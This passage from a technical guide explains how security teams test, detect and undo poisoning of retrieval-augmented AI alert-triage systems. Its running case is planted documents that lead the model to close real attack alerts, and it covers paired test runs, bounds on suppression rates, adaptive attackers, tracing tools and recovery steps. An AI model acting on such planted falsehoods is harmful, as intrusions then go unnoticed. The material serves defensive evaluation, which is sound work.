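Evidence from other fields is mixed. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent. That figure isn't comparable with Bono's 46 percent, because the 560 include cases in which the advice was right. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the errors larger. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found excessive reliance on automated advice and four that didn't. The effects were weaker when experts did their usual work. Bono's participants still deferred, although they were professionals whom Microsoft paid partly for accuracy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the effect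 varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

The interface is the easiest of these to change. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that explanations can increase reliance on wrong advice unless people can easily check them. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces that reliance. A triage system could first show an analyst the alert and the trusted evidence, then show its own verdict only after she has recorded hers. This takes more of her time, so it makes most sense for alerts the system would have closed because of something an outsider could have written.

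## How can a team test whether planted documents would hide an attack?

Whether planted documents would hide an attack depends on the team's model, corpus and filters, and on which alerts it lets the software close. Published experiments can't settle this, so the team has to test its own system. The basic method is a paired test, in which the team runs the same attack alerts against a clean corpus and a poisoned one, changing nothing else. It then counts the alerts that the system escalated with the clean corpus but closed with the poisoned one.

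### Setting up the two runs

The test needs an isolated copy of the system. On the live system, planted documents could mislead analysts about real alerts, and the resulting false tickets could stay in the corpus after the test. The copy should have the same model version, prompts, filters and closing rules as the live system, but it should not be able to write to the live SIEM, ticketing system or corpus. A simulated model is a poor substitute for the real one. For classification, the success rates that Pandey and Bhujang's simulator predicted had a correlation of only 0.22 with the real rates, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

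1. Save the state of the copy, including the corpus. Record the answers from outside services such as VirusTotal, so that both runs get the same ones.
2. Run all the alerts with the clean corpus. Save the retrieved passages, the model's verdict and the action the software takes.
3. Restore the saved state, add the planted documents and index them.
4. Run the same alerts again and save the same records.
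5. Compare the two results for each alert, then delete the copy.

If the team skipped the restoration in step 3, tickets from the first run could affect the second. But some products save verdicts and retrieve them later, and a team using one should also test what happens when the copy keeps its tickets. Xu and colleagues recommend this kind of test across several sessions.

The team should submit the planted documents by the route an attacker would use, such as a public feed, so that the test includes the entry checks. If those checks reject a document, the team learns nothing about the rest of the system. The team can then add the document directly to the index to test retrieval, or put it in the prompt to test the model. Park and colleagues similarly gave some agents the planted write-up and made others find it.

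### Choosing the alerts

The attack alerts should cover the kinds of attack the team expects the system to handle, with several examples of each. The team should keep some of these kinds out of all earlier tuning. Holding back individual alerts isn't enough, because an alert from a familiar attack may differ from the tuning examples only in its domain and time. Canale's detection rules missed most attacks of the kinds left out of tuning, so results on familiar attacks can greatly overstate how well a system handles new ones.

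The test also needs harmless activity that resembles an attack, such as an administrator running a remote-control program at night or a backup service sending many files to a new domain. Without such cases, a system that escalated everything would get a perfect score. Pandey and Bhujang included 80 benign logs in each condition for this reason. A few cases should depend on accurate reassurances, such as a notice that a company has recovered a hijacked domain, to show whether the defence also rejects true corrections.

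The people who write the planted documents shouldn't see all the alerts. Xu and colleagues found that 14 of 15 evaluation studies mainly used questions fixed in advance. Of the 64 attack studies, 31 dealt with questions or records that the attacker didn't know beforehand, but only two of the 56 defence studies did, and both protect confidential data. A false report about an attacker's tool could affect any later alert that involves the tool. The team can test this by showing the writers half of the alerts about the tool and measuring suppression on the other half.

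### Separating the effect from chance

A model can change its verdict between two identical runs. Suppose the planted documents have no effect on a system that escalates each attack alert 90 percent of the time. Comparing one clean run with one poisoned run would still show an apparent suppression rate of about 10 percent.

A second clean run measures this variation. Another useful run adds neutral documents, which cover the same subjects as the planted ones but make no false claim. Any added document can push a useful passage out of the prompt, and this run separates that effect from the effect of the falsehood.

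Suppose a team tests 64 attack alerts and 80 harmless look-alikes. The first clean run escalates 60 of the attack alerts, so those 60 are the ones that planted documents could suppress. The other runs might give these results:

| Run | Closed, of the 60 attack alerts | Escalated, of the 80 look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Second clean run | 3 | 22 |
| Neutral documents added | 4 | 23 |
| Planted documents added | 18 | 21 |

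The measured suppression rate is 18/60, or 30 percent. Chance accounts for about 5 percentage points of that, and the neutral documents added only one closure, so most of the effect comes from the false claims.

Running each alert more times gives a better estimate of how often the system escalates it. If the system escalates an alert in nine of ten clean runs and four of ten poisoned ones, the alert's chance of reaching an analyst has fallen by about 50 percentage points. The team should decide before the test how many of the ten runs must end in escalation for the alert to count as escalated. Ten runs of one alert still count as one alert, because they don't show how the system handles other attacks.

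### What each measure shows

The suppression rate shows whether the whole system failed, but the team needs other measures to find which part caused the failure and what drawbacks the defence has.

| Measure | What a high value means | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Poison inclusion rate | Retrieval and its filters let planted passages into the prompt | An average of 20 percent could mean one planted passage in every prompt of five, or five in every fifth prompt |
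| Poison adoption rate | The model relied on the false claim | An explanation can repeat the claim although the verdict rests on other evidence |
| Suppression rate | The system closed attacks that it would otherwise have escalated | It leaves out attacks that the system misses even with a clean corpus |
| False-positive rate | The system escalates harmless activity | A set of easy harmless alerts makes the rate look better than it is |
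| Refusal rate | The system often reaches no verdict | A refusal is safe only if the software then keeps the alert open |

The team can measure adoption by applying the removal test described earlier to the model's own verdict, before any closing rule takes effect. If the adoption rate is 50 percent but the suppression rate is only 2 percent, the model adopted many of the false claims but the rules kept the alerts open, so relaxing those rules later would be dangerous. If both rates are zero because the inclusion rate is zero, the test hasn't shown how the model would treat a planted document that got through.

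Downgrades need a separate count because a downgraded alert is still open, even at the bottom of the queue. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, downgrades stayed below 8 percent in every classification condition, so the attacks mostly worked by changing the label to "benign". A planted document that makes a threat seem minor could instead cause mostly downgrades. For vulnerability triage, where the usual harm is a delayed repair, the downgrade count may be the main result.

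### A small fall in accuracy can hide a total failure

Suppose a test set contains 10,000 alerts, 100 of them from attacks. The system escalates all 100 with the clean corpus. With the poisoned corpus, it closes all four alerts from one family of attacks, such as file theft through newly registered domains, and its other verdicts stay the same.

- Overall accuracy falls by 4/10,000, or 0.04 percentage points.
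- The overall suppression rate is 4/100, or 4 percent.
- The suppression rate for that family is 4/4, or 100 percent.

An intruder who steals files this way avoids detection, so the team should report the suppression rate for each family. But four alerts are too few to measure that rate precisely. Even if the true rate for the family were 47 percent, all four would be suppressed about one time in twenty. The team should run more test alerts for any family with a bad result before deciding how serious the weakness is.

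### What zero suppressed alerts can prove

If planted documents suppress none of 60 attack alerts, the true suppression rate could still be above zero. With a true rate s and independent alerts, the probability of seeing no suppression in n alerts is (1 − s)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of s at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

(1 − s)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so s = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

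The team can therefore rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a suppression rate above about 5 percent. This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of alerts tested, here 3/60. Lowering it to 1 percent takes about 300 alerts with no suppressions, and lowering it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000.

A perfect score on 60 alerts wouldn't show that the software in the previous section's cost example stays within its limit when attackers plant documents. The limit was closing at most 9 percent of attacks. If the software already closes 5 percent with a clean corpus, and planted documents could hide up to 4.9 percent of the rest, the total could reach 5 + 0.95 × 4.9, or about 9.7 percent.

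The calculation also assumes that each alert is an independent test. If the 60 alerts come from 16 families, and all the alerts in a family tend to succeed or fail together, the evidence is closer to 16 tests than to 60. Zero failures in 16 tests gives an upper bound of about 17 percent. Adding new kinds of attack therefore usually strengthens the test more than adding near-copies of old ones. The bound covers only the kinds of planted document the team tried, however many alerts it uses.

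### Testing against an attacker who adapts

A fixed set of planted documents only tests the defence against an attacker who knows nothing about it. An attacker can learn about a defence from a vendor's documentation or a published paper, or by watching which alerts lead to a response. In TRIS, rewording alone got many more attacks past the first two checks.

Xu and colleagues propose testing every defence against an attacker who knows all its details except those meant to be secret. The testers would know, for example, that the team scores sources by reputation, but wouldn't have a trusted publisher's password. If an attacker could plausibly steal such a password, that case is a separate test with its own result.

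Before the test starts, the team should set the attacker's limits, including how many documents the testers may plant, which sources they may write to, how many attempts they get and whether they see the system's verdicts. The testers develop their documents using one set of alerts, then hand over the final versions, which the team tests once on alerts that nobody has used before. The team should report the attack's success rate after the first attempt and after the last, because the gap can be large, as it was for cover stories against the smaller model in Canale's test. If the team changes its defence after seeing the final result, it needs fresh alerts for the next test.

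Success rates from different tests aren't comparable unless the tests set the same limits. Xu and colleagues note that studies differ in what the attacker knows, how much the attacker may add and what counts as success, so nobody can rank defences by their reported figures. They also found no shared software for testing any defence against a standard set of attacks, and they propose a specification for it. Until that software exists, a team comparing two products has to run both through the same test.

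The planted documents are dangerous if they leave the test, so the testers should keep them in the isolated copy, record a hash of each file, and check afterwards that none of the hashes appears in the live corpus.

### What official guidance covers

Official guidance can help a team describe the attacker and choose controls. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues' *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), published by the US standards agency NIST, is a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. OECD's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of AI policies updated in May 2026, still refers to it. The taxonomy classifies attacks by the stage in a system's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A team can use these categories to describe the attacker in a paired test, but the taxonomy doesn't set a limit on how many suppressed alerts are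 acceptable. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (2026) lists a series of documents on security controls, including one for generative AI and one for agents.

OWASP, a community that publishes guidance on software security, ranks the main risks for applications built on language models and released its current list in August (OWASP, 2026). According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), "Data and Model Poisoning" is fifth and "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses", the entry closest to corpus poisoning, is ninth, with its scope unchanged from the previous edition. In that edition, OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* recommends accepting data only from trusted and verified sources, auditing the corpus regularly and keeping retrieval logs that nobody can alter. A team also needs those logs to calculate the inclusion rate.

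The entry's recommendations don't include a test for hidden attacks, and its one example of poisoning is a job applicant's CV with invisible instructions. Software that finds hidden text would catch that CV but not a plain false statement about a domain. The entry's ninth place in the ranking doesn't mean the risk is small for a SOC. According to Invicti, a vote among practitioners determines three quarters of each ranking, and 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases determine the rest. An attack that a triage system wrongly closed would probably never enter such a database.

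A team can find attacks to include in its test in ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, which is separate from its ATT&CK catalogue. MITRE's *RAG Poisoning* covers false or misleading information as well as prompt injection, so it fits this attack better than OWASP's example does. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) also has a category for avoiding detection by AI-based security software, and a team can combine the two to describe detection suppression. A related technique, poisoning the data that an agent reads through its tools, is labelled "Feasible", while some other techniques are labelled "Realized". ATLAS is less helpful for defences, since D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defensive measures, doesn't yet link anything to RAG poisoning.

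The main US government guidance on data is NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025). CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) lists the FBI and international partners among the guidance's publishers and recommends it to federal agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and others. The guidance covers data used in operation as well as in training, so it applies to a retrieval corpus. ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security* lists the guidance's three areas of risk as the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift (gradual change in the data). The guidance's first two steps are to check that sources are reliable and accurate and to protect the data's integrity. Integrity checks have the same limit as signatures, and a team may have nothing to check a report's accuracy against if the domain is newly registered.

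### What belongs in the assurance file

An assurance file collects the evidence that a system is safe enough for the decisions a team gives it. Someone who wasn't involved in the test should be able to judge from the file whether the evidence supports that conclusion. Xu and colleagues propose that studies of RAG security record at least the attacker's knowledge and limits, the system's configuration, whether the attacker adapted, the loss of usefulness and speed, and the uncertainty. A team that lets software close alerts needs several more items.

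| Record | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Decision under test | What the system may close, downgrade or exclude by itself, and the highest suppression rate the team accepts |
| System | Versions of the model, prompts, retriever, filters and closing rules, with a hash of the saved corpus |
| Attacker | Knowledge of the defence, sources open to the attacker, number of documents and attempts, and access to verdicts |
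| Alerts | Number in each attack family, families kept out of tuning, and harmless look-alikes |
| Planted documents | The kind of false claim, the route into the corpus and the hash of each file, with the text in restricted storage |
| Results | All five measures and the downgrades, for each family, with the second clean run for comparison |
| Uncertainty | Number of runs, upper bounds, and how far the alerts are independent |
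| Cost | Extra reviews for analysts and extra seconds per alert |
| Failures | Every suppressed alert, with its retrieved passages, the cause and what the team changed |
| Expiry | Changes that require a new test, and attacks that the team didn't try |

The team's conclusion should cover only what it tested. For example, it might write that planted documents suppressed none of 60 attack alerts from 16 families when testers who knew the filters could add two public reports per alert and make eight attempts. It should give the 5 percent and 17 percent upper bounds next to that result and state that it did not test false internal tickets. A manager could then reasonably let the system close some alerts based on public reports, but would not yet have evidence to justify letting it rely on past cases.

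A new model, threat feed or closing rule can change the result, so the team should repeat the test whenever it adds one. Between tests, the team has to watch the live system for signs of poisoning.

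## How can a team find poisoning in a live system and undo it?

Poisoning that hides attacks is hard to notice because its only visible sign is a closed alert that nobody reads. Analysts soon complain about false alarms, which waste their time, but a suppressed alert comes with a plausible explanation and shortens their queue, so the team may even think the system has improved. The team therefore has to actively look for suppressed alerts.

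### How many closed alerts to review

The most direct method is to have analysts re-examine a random sample of closed alerts. Let N be the number of closed alerts, D the number of suppressed attack alerts among them and n the number that analysts review. The chance of missing all the suppressed ones is roughly:

P(miss) ≈ (1 − n/N)^D

Suppose the software closes 900 alerts a day, or 27,000 a month, and nine of these come from file theft through newly registered domains. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the nine, analysts would have to review a sample of about 7,600 alerts. At $30 per review, that would cost about $228,000 a month. A sample of 100 would give them only a 3 percent chance.

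Sampling by alert type requires fewer reviews. If 300 of the closed alerts involve data sent to a domain that the company had never contacted before, and all nine are among them, about 85 reviews give the same 95 percent chance. The team doesn't know which type is affected, but 85 reviews for each of 20 types of that size would total 1,700, less than a quarter of 7,600. The types to sample first are those whose closures often rely on text that outsiders can write.

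These figures assume that reviewers recognise every suppressed alert they see. If they caught only 54 percent, as in Bono's experiment, the team would need about 157 reviews instead of 85. Sampling is also poor at finding isolated cases. If the intruder caused only one alert, the team would have to review 285 of the 300 to have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

A detector such as RevPRAG could help choose which alerts to review. At the 98 percent detection rate and 1 percent false-alarm rate that Tan and colleagues measured, it would flag about 279 of the 27,000 closed alerts. About one in 31 of those flagged would be a suppressed attack, compared with one in 3,000 of all closed alerts. But RevPRAG labels each answer by finding the most similar example in a labelled set. Those examples came from known attacks on models with at most 13 billion parameters, so it may do worse on a new attack.

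### Signs that don't depend on sampling

A team can also replay a fixed set of known attack alerts every night through an isolated copy of the system with that day's corpus. Unlike in the tests before deployment, nobody plants any documents, so if the system closes an alert it used to escalate, that suggests a recent change. The team should first repeat the run, because verdicts also vary by chance. If the system still closes the alert and 64 documents have arrived since the last good run, the team can add half of them to the old corpus, check whether the alert closes, and keep halving the suspect group. Six rounds are enough to isolate a single responsible document.

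Replay is best at catching broad falsehoods, such as a claim that an attacker's tool is harmless. It would probably miss a report about cedar-ledger.example, because the replayed attacks use older domains.

Detection rules that don't use the corpus cover some of this gap. For example, a rule could flag any laptop that sends more than a gigabyte to a domain it first contacted that week, regardless of the triage verdict. When the rule's result and the triage verdict conflict, an analyst looks at the alert. The team can also search its closed alerts whenever a trusted source names a new malicious domain. This search can find even a single suppressed alert, though perhaps weeks late.

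The team can also track which new documents appear in the prompts of closed alerts. If a report that arrived on Monday appears in the prompts of 40 closed alerts by Wednesday, someone should read it. Many of these reports will be genuine, like a vendor's notice about a faulty update that triggers thousands of alerts. A planted report about one domain may affect only three alerts, too few to stand out, so the team should also list every closure that depended on a single new document from outside. Xu and colleagues similarly recommend basing defences on provenance, behaviour across many queries and causal influence instead of unusual-looking text.

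### What to log for each verdict

After finding a wrong verdict, the team needs to reconstruct how the system reached it. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) logs the ranked search results with their identifiers, the exact passages used and their positions in the prompt, the full prompt, and the answer. A security team also needs to know what the system did after giving the verdict.

| Record | What the team can do with it |
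|---|---|
| The alert and every search query | Repeat the searches, including those an agent made later in its investigation |
| Each retrieved document's identifier, version, rank and score | Find every verdict that used the document, even if someone has since edited it |
| The full prompt, with the position of each passage | Run the prompt again without one passage |
| The version and settings of the model | Tell a change in the model from a change in the corpus |
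| The verdict, explanation and confidence | Compare them with the result of a new run |
| The action taken, and any ticket, summary or exclusion based on it | Follow a false claim to everything it influenced |

Logging 1,000 alerts a day at 100 kilobytes each would take about 37 gigabytes a year, so storage is rarely a reason to leave anything out of the logs. The logs must stay outside the searchable corpus because they contain copies of any poisoned passages. A team that uses a commercial product should check which of these records it can export.

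### Tracing a wrong answer to its documents

The removal test described earlier works for a few passages, but other planted texts may rank just below those in the prompt and move up when the team deletes the ones above them. RAGForensics, introduced in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), is designed to find these as well. After a user reports a question and the wrong answer it produced, the software retrieves the top k texts for that question, and a language model judges whether each one encourages the wrong answer. The software removes those that do and retrieves again until it has found k texts that don't.

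The researchers tested it on 50 wrong answers for each of three attacks on three sets of general-knowledge questions. It classified at least 97.4 percent of the texts correctly and missed at most 3.2 percent of the planted ones. A simpler method, asking the model which texts it had used, missed 17 to 33 percent of the texts planted by PoisonedRAG. A triage agent's own explanation therefore does not reliably identify the documents behind its verdict.

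RAGForensics then reruns the question without the flagged texts. If the same wrong answer comes back, the researchers conclude that no attack caused it. That conclusion could be wrong in a SOC, because a cover story in the alert itself would still be there after the flagged texts were removed. The judging model also doesn't check whether a text is true, so it would flag an honest but outdated report as readily as a planted one.

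The same researchers went on to build RAGOrigin, which Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, tested on seven datasets and 15 attacks. It first decides how far down the ranking to search. The software gives the model the texts ranked 1 to 5, then 6 to 10 and so on, and stops when only half of the groups produce the wrong answer. If the first two groups produce it and the next two don't, the search covers 20 texts. Each text u then receives a responsibility score:

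RS(u) = (ES(u) + SC(u) + GC(u)) / 3

ES measures how similar the text is to the question, SC measures how well a small language model can predict the question from the text, and GC measures how probable the text makes the wrong answer. The software puts all three on the same scale and averages them. It then sorts the texts into two clusters and treats the cluster with the higher average score as poisoned.

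In the main tests, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3 percent of genuine texts and missed fewer than 1 percent of planted ones. One search took about two seconds on a machine with eight GPUs and cost less than a tenth of a cent. When Zhang and colleagues limited the search to the top five texts, RAGOrigin missed between 35 and 80 percent of the planted texts in six of nine attacks. This may be partly because it sorts the texts into two clusters, so it labels some as genuine even if all five are planted. For the same reason, it can flag genuine texts when none are planted, so a team should confirm its result with a removal test.

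RAGOrigin's advantage over RAGForensics depends on the attacker's aim. Four attacks designed to make the system refuse to answer still succeeded 55 to 97 percent of the time after deletion of the documents RAGForensics flagged. Five attacks that aimed at a chosen wrong answer, as suppression does, succeeded at most 5 percent of the time after deletion based on either method.

Sometimes only one sentence in a useful report is false. To find it, Cui and Liu's RAGCharacter method blanks out parts of the logged prompt and runs it again. It tests up to five passages, then up to five sentences in the most influential passage, then shorter phrases, and can repeat this for three rounds. Cui and Liu tested it with five attacks and six models. They report that it struck a better balance than the other methods they compared, finding the false text without flagging too much of the genuine text around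 it.

Triage would be harder for RAGCharacter. It first looks for passages that contain the wrong answer, which works when the answer is a city's name, but a planted report can lead to a "false positive" verdict without containing those words. If the system has saved its wrong verdicts, all five passages in the prompt may be false, and RAGCharacter's three rounds can remove only three spans of text.

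All three methods work only after someone notices the wrong answer, so for suppressed alerts they depend on reviews, replay or independent rules. Both papers on tracing whole documents also assume that users report honestly. An intruder with an analyst's account could report a correct "malicious" verdict as wrong, and the tracer would then flag the genuine warnings as poisoned. An analyst should therefore confirm the error before anyone deletes a document.

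### One planted report and what it leaves behind

The tracing studies measure success by asking the same question again after deleting the flagged texts. In a SOC, the damage can extend beyond the answer to that question. For example, one planted report about cedar-ledger.example might enter the corpus on 1 May.

| Date | What happens | What remains if the team deletes only the report |
|---|---|---|
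| 3, 5 and 9 May | The software closes three alerts about the domain and saves three tickets | Three false tickets in the corpus |
| 10 May | An automatic weekly summary lists the domain among ordinary business services | A false summary in the corpus |
| 11 May | The software closes an alert about a second domain because it resembles the earlier cases | A closed alert and a fourth false ticket |
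| 12 May | An analyst reads the tickets and excludes the first domain from alerting for 90 days | No alerts about the domain until August |
| 26 May | A reviewer recognises the alert of 9 May as a real attack | |

The report has led to six other false or harmful records: four tickets, a summary and an exclusion. If the team deletes only the report, the laptop can keep sending files without raising an alert. If the team also lifts the exclusion, the system may retrieve the four tickets and the summary for the next alert, filling all five places in the prompt.

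### Recovery, step by step

The response to the intrusion itself, such as disconnecting the laptop, should start at once. Meanwhile, the team repairs the triage system in this order:

1. **Stop automatic closing.** The software may still assess alerts, but it leaves them open and stops lowering priorities or adding exclusions. If analysts can't read 900 extra alerts a day, they start with those that the software would have closed because of outsiders' text.
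2. **Freeze the corpus.** The team stops imports and the saving of tickets, then copies the corpus, its index and the logs. If it deleted the report first, it could no longer repeat the wrong verdict or prove what caused it.
3. **Find everything that came from the report.** The logs show which verdicts had the report in their prompts and which tickets the software saved from them. The team then searches for verdicts and summaries that used those tickets, and continues until it finds nothing new. It also checks other documents from the same account. Because people may not record why they added an exclusion, the team reviews every exclusion since 1 May.
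4. **Restore a clean version.** The team goes back to the copy of 30 April and adds the later documents that have no link to the affected ones, so that it doesn't lose a month of genuine intelligence. It rebuilds the index, because an old index can still return deleted text. It also removes the exclusion from the SIEM. If the same account published anything before 1 May, the team needs an older copy or has to remove those documents too.
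5. **Judge the affected alerts again.** Analysts reopen all four closed alerts, including the one about the second domain. The exclusion also prevented alerts from 12 to 26 May, so the team runs its detection rules on the stored logs for those two weeks. It can do this only if it has kept the logs.
6. **Warn everyone who shares the source.** The feed's operator and its other subscribers need the report's identifier and hash, the account that published it and the claim that was false. So does any partner who received the weekly summary. The team should send the warning through a channel that the attacker can't write to. It should also mark the document as withdrawn in a form that software can read, because a retrieval system could otherwise fetch a warning that quotes the false claim and treat the quotation as evidence.

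Before the team turns automatic closing back on, it replays its known attacks and the four reopened alerts on the restored system. It should also replay them with the domain names changed, because a system that only recognizes cedar-ledger.example as malicious could still accept the same story about the attacker's next domain.
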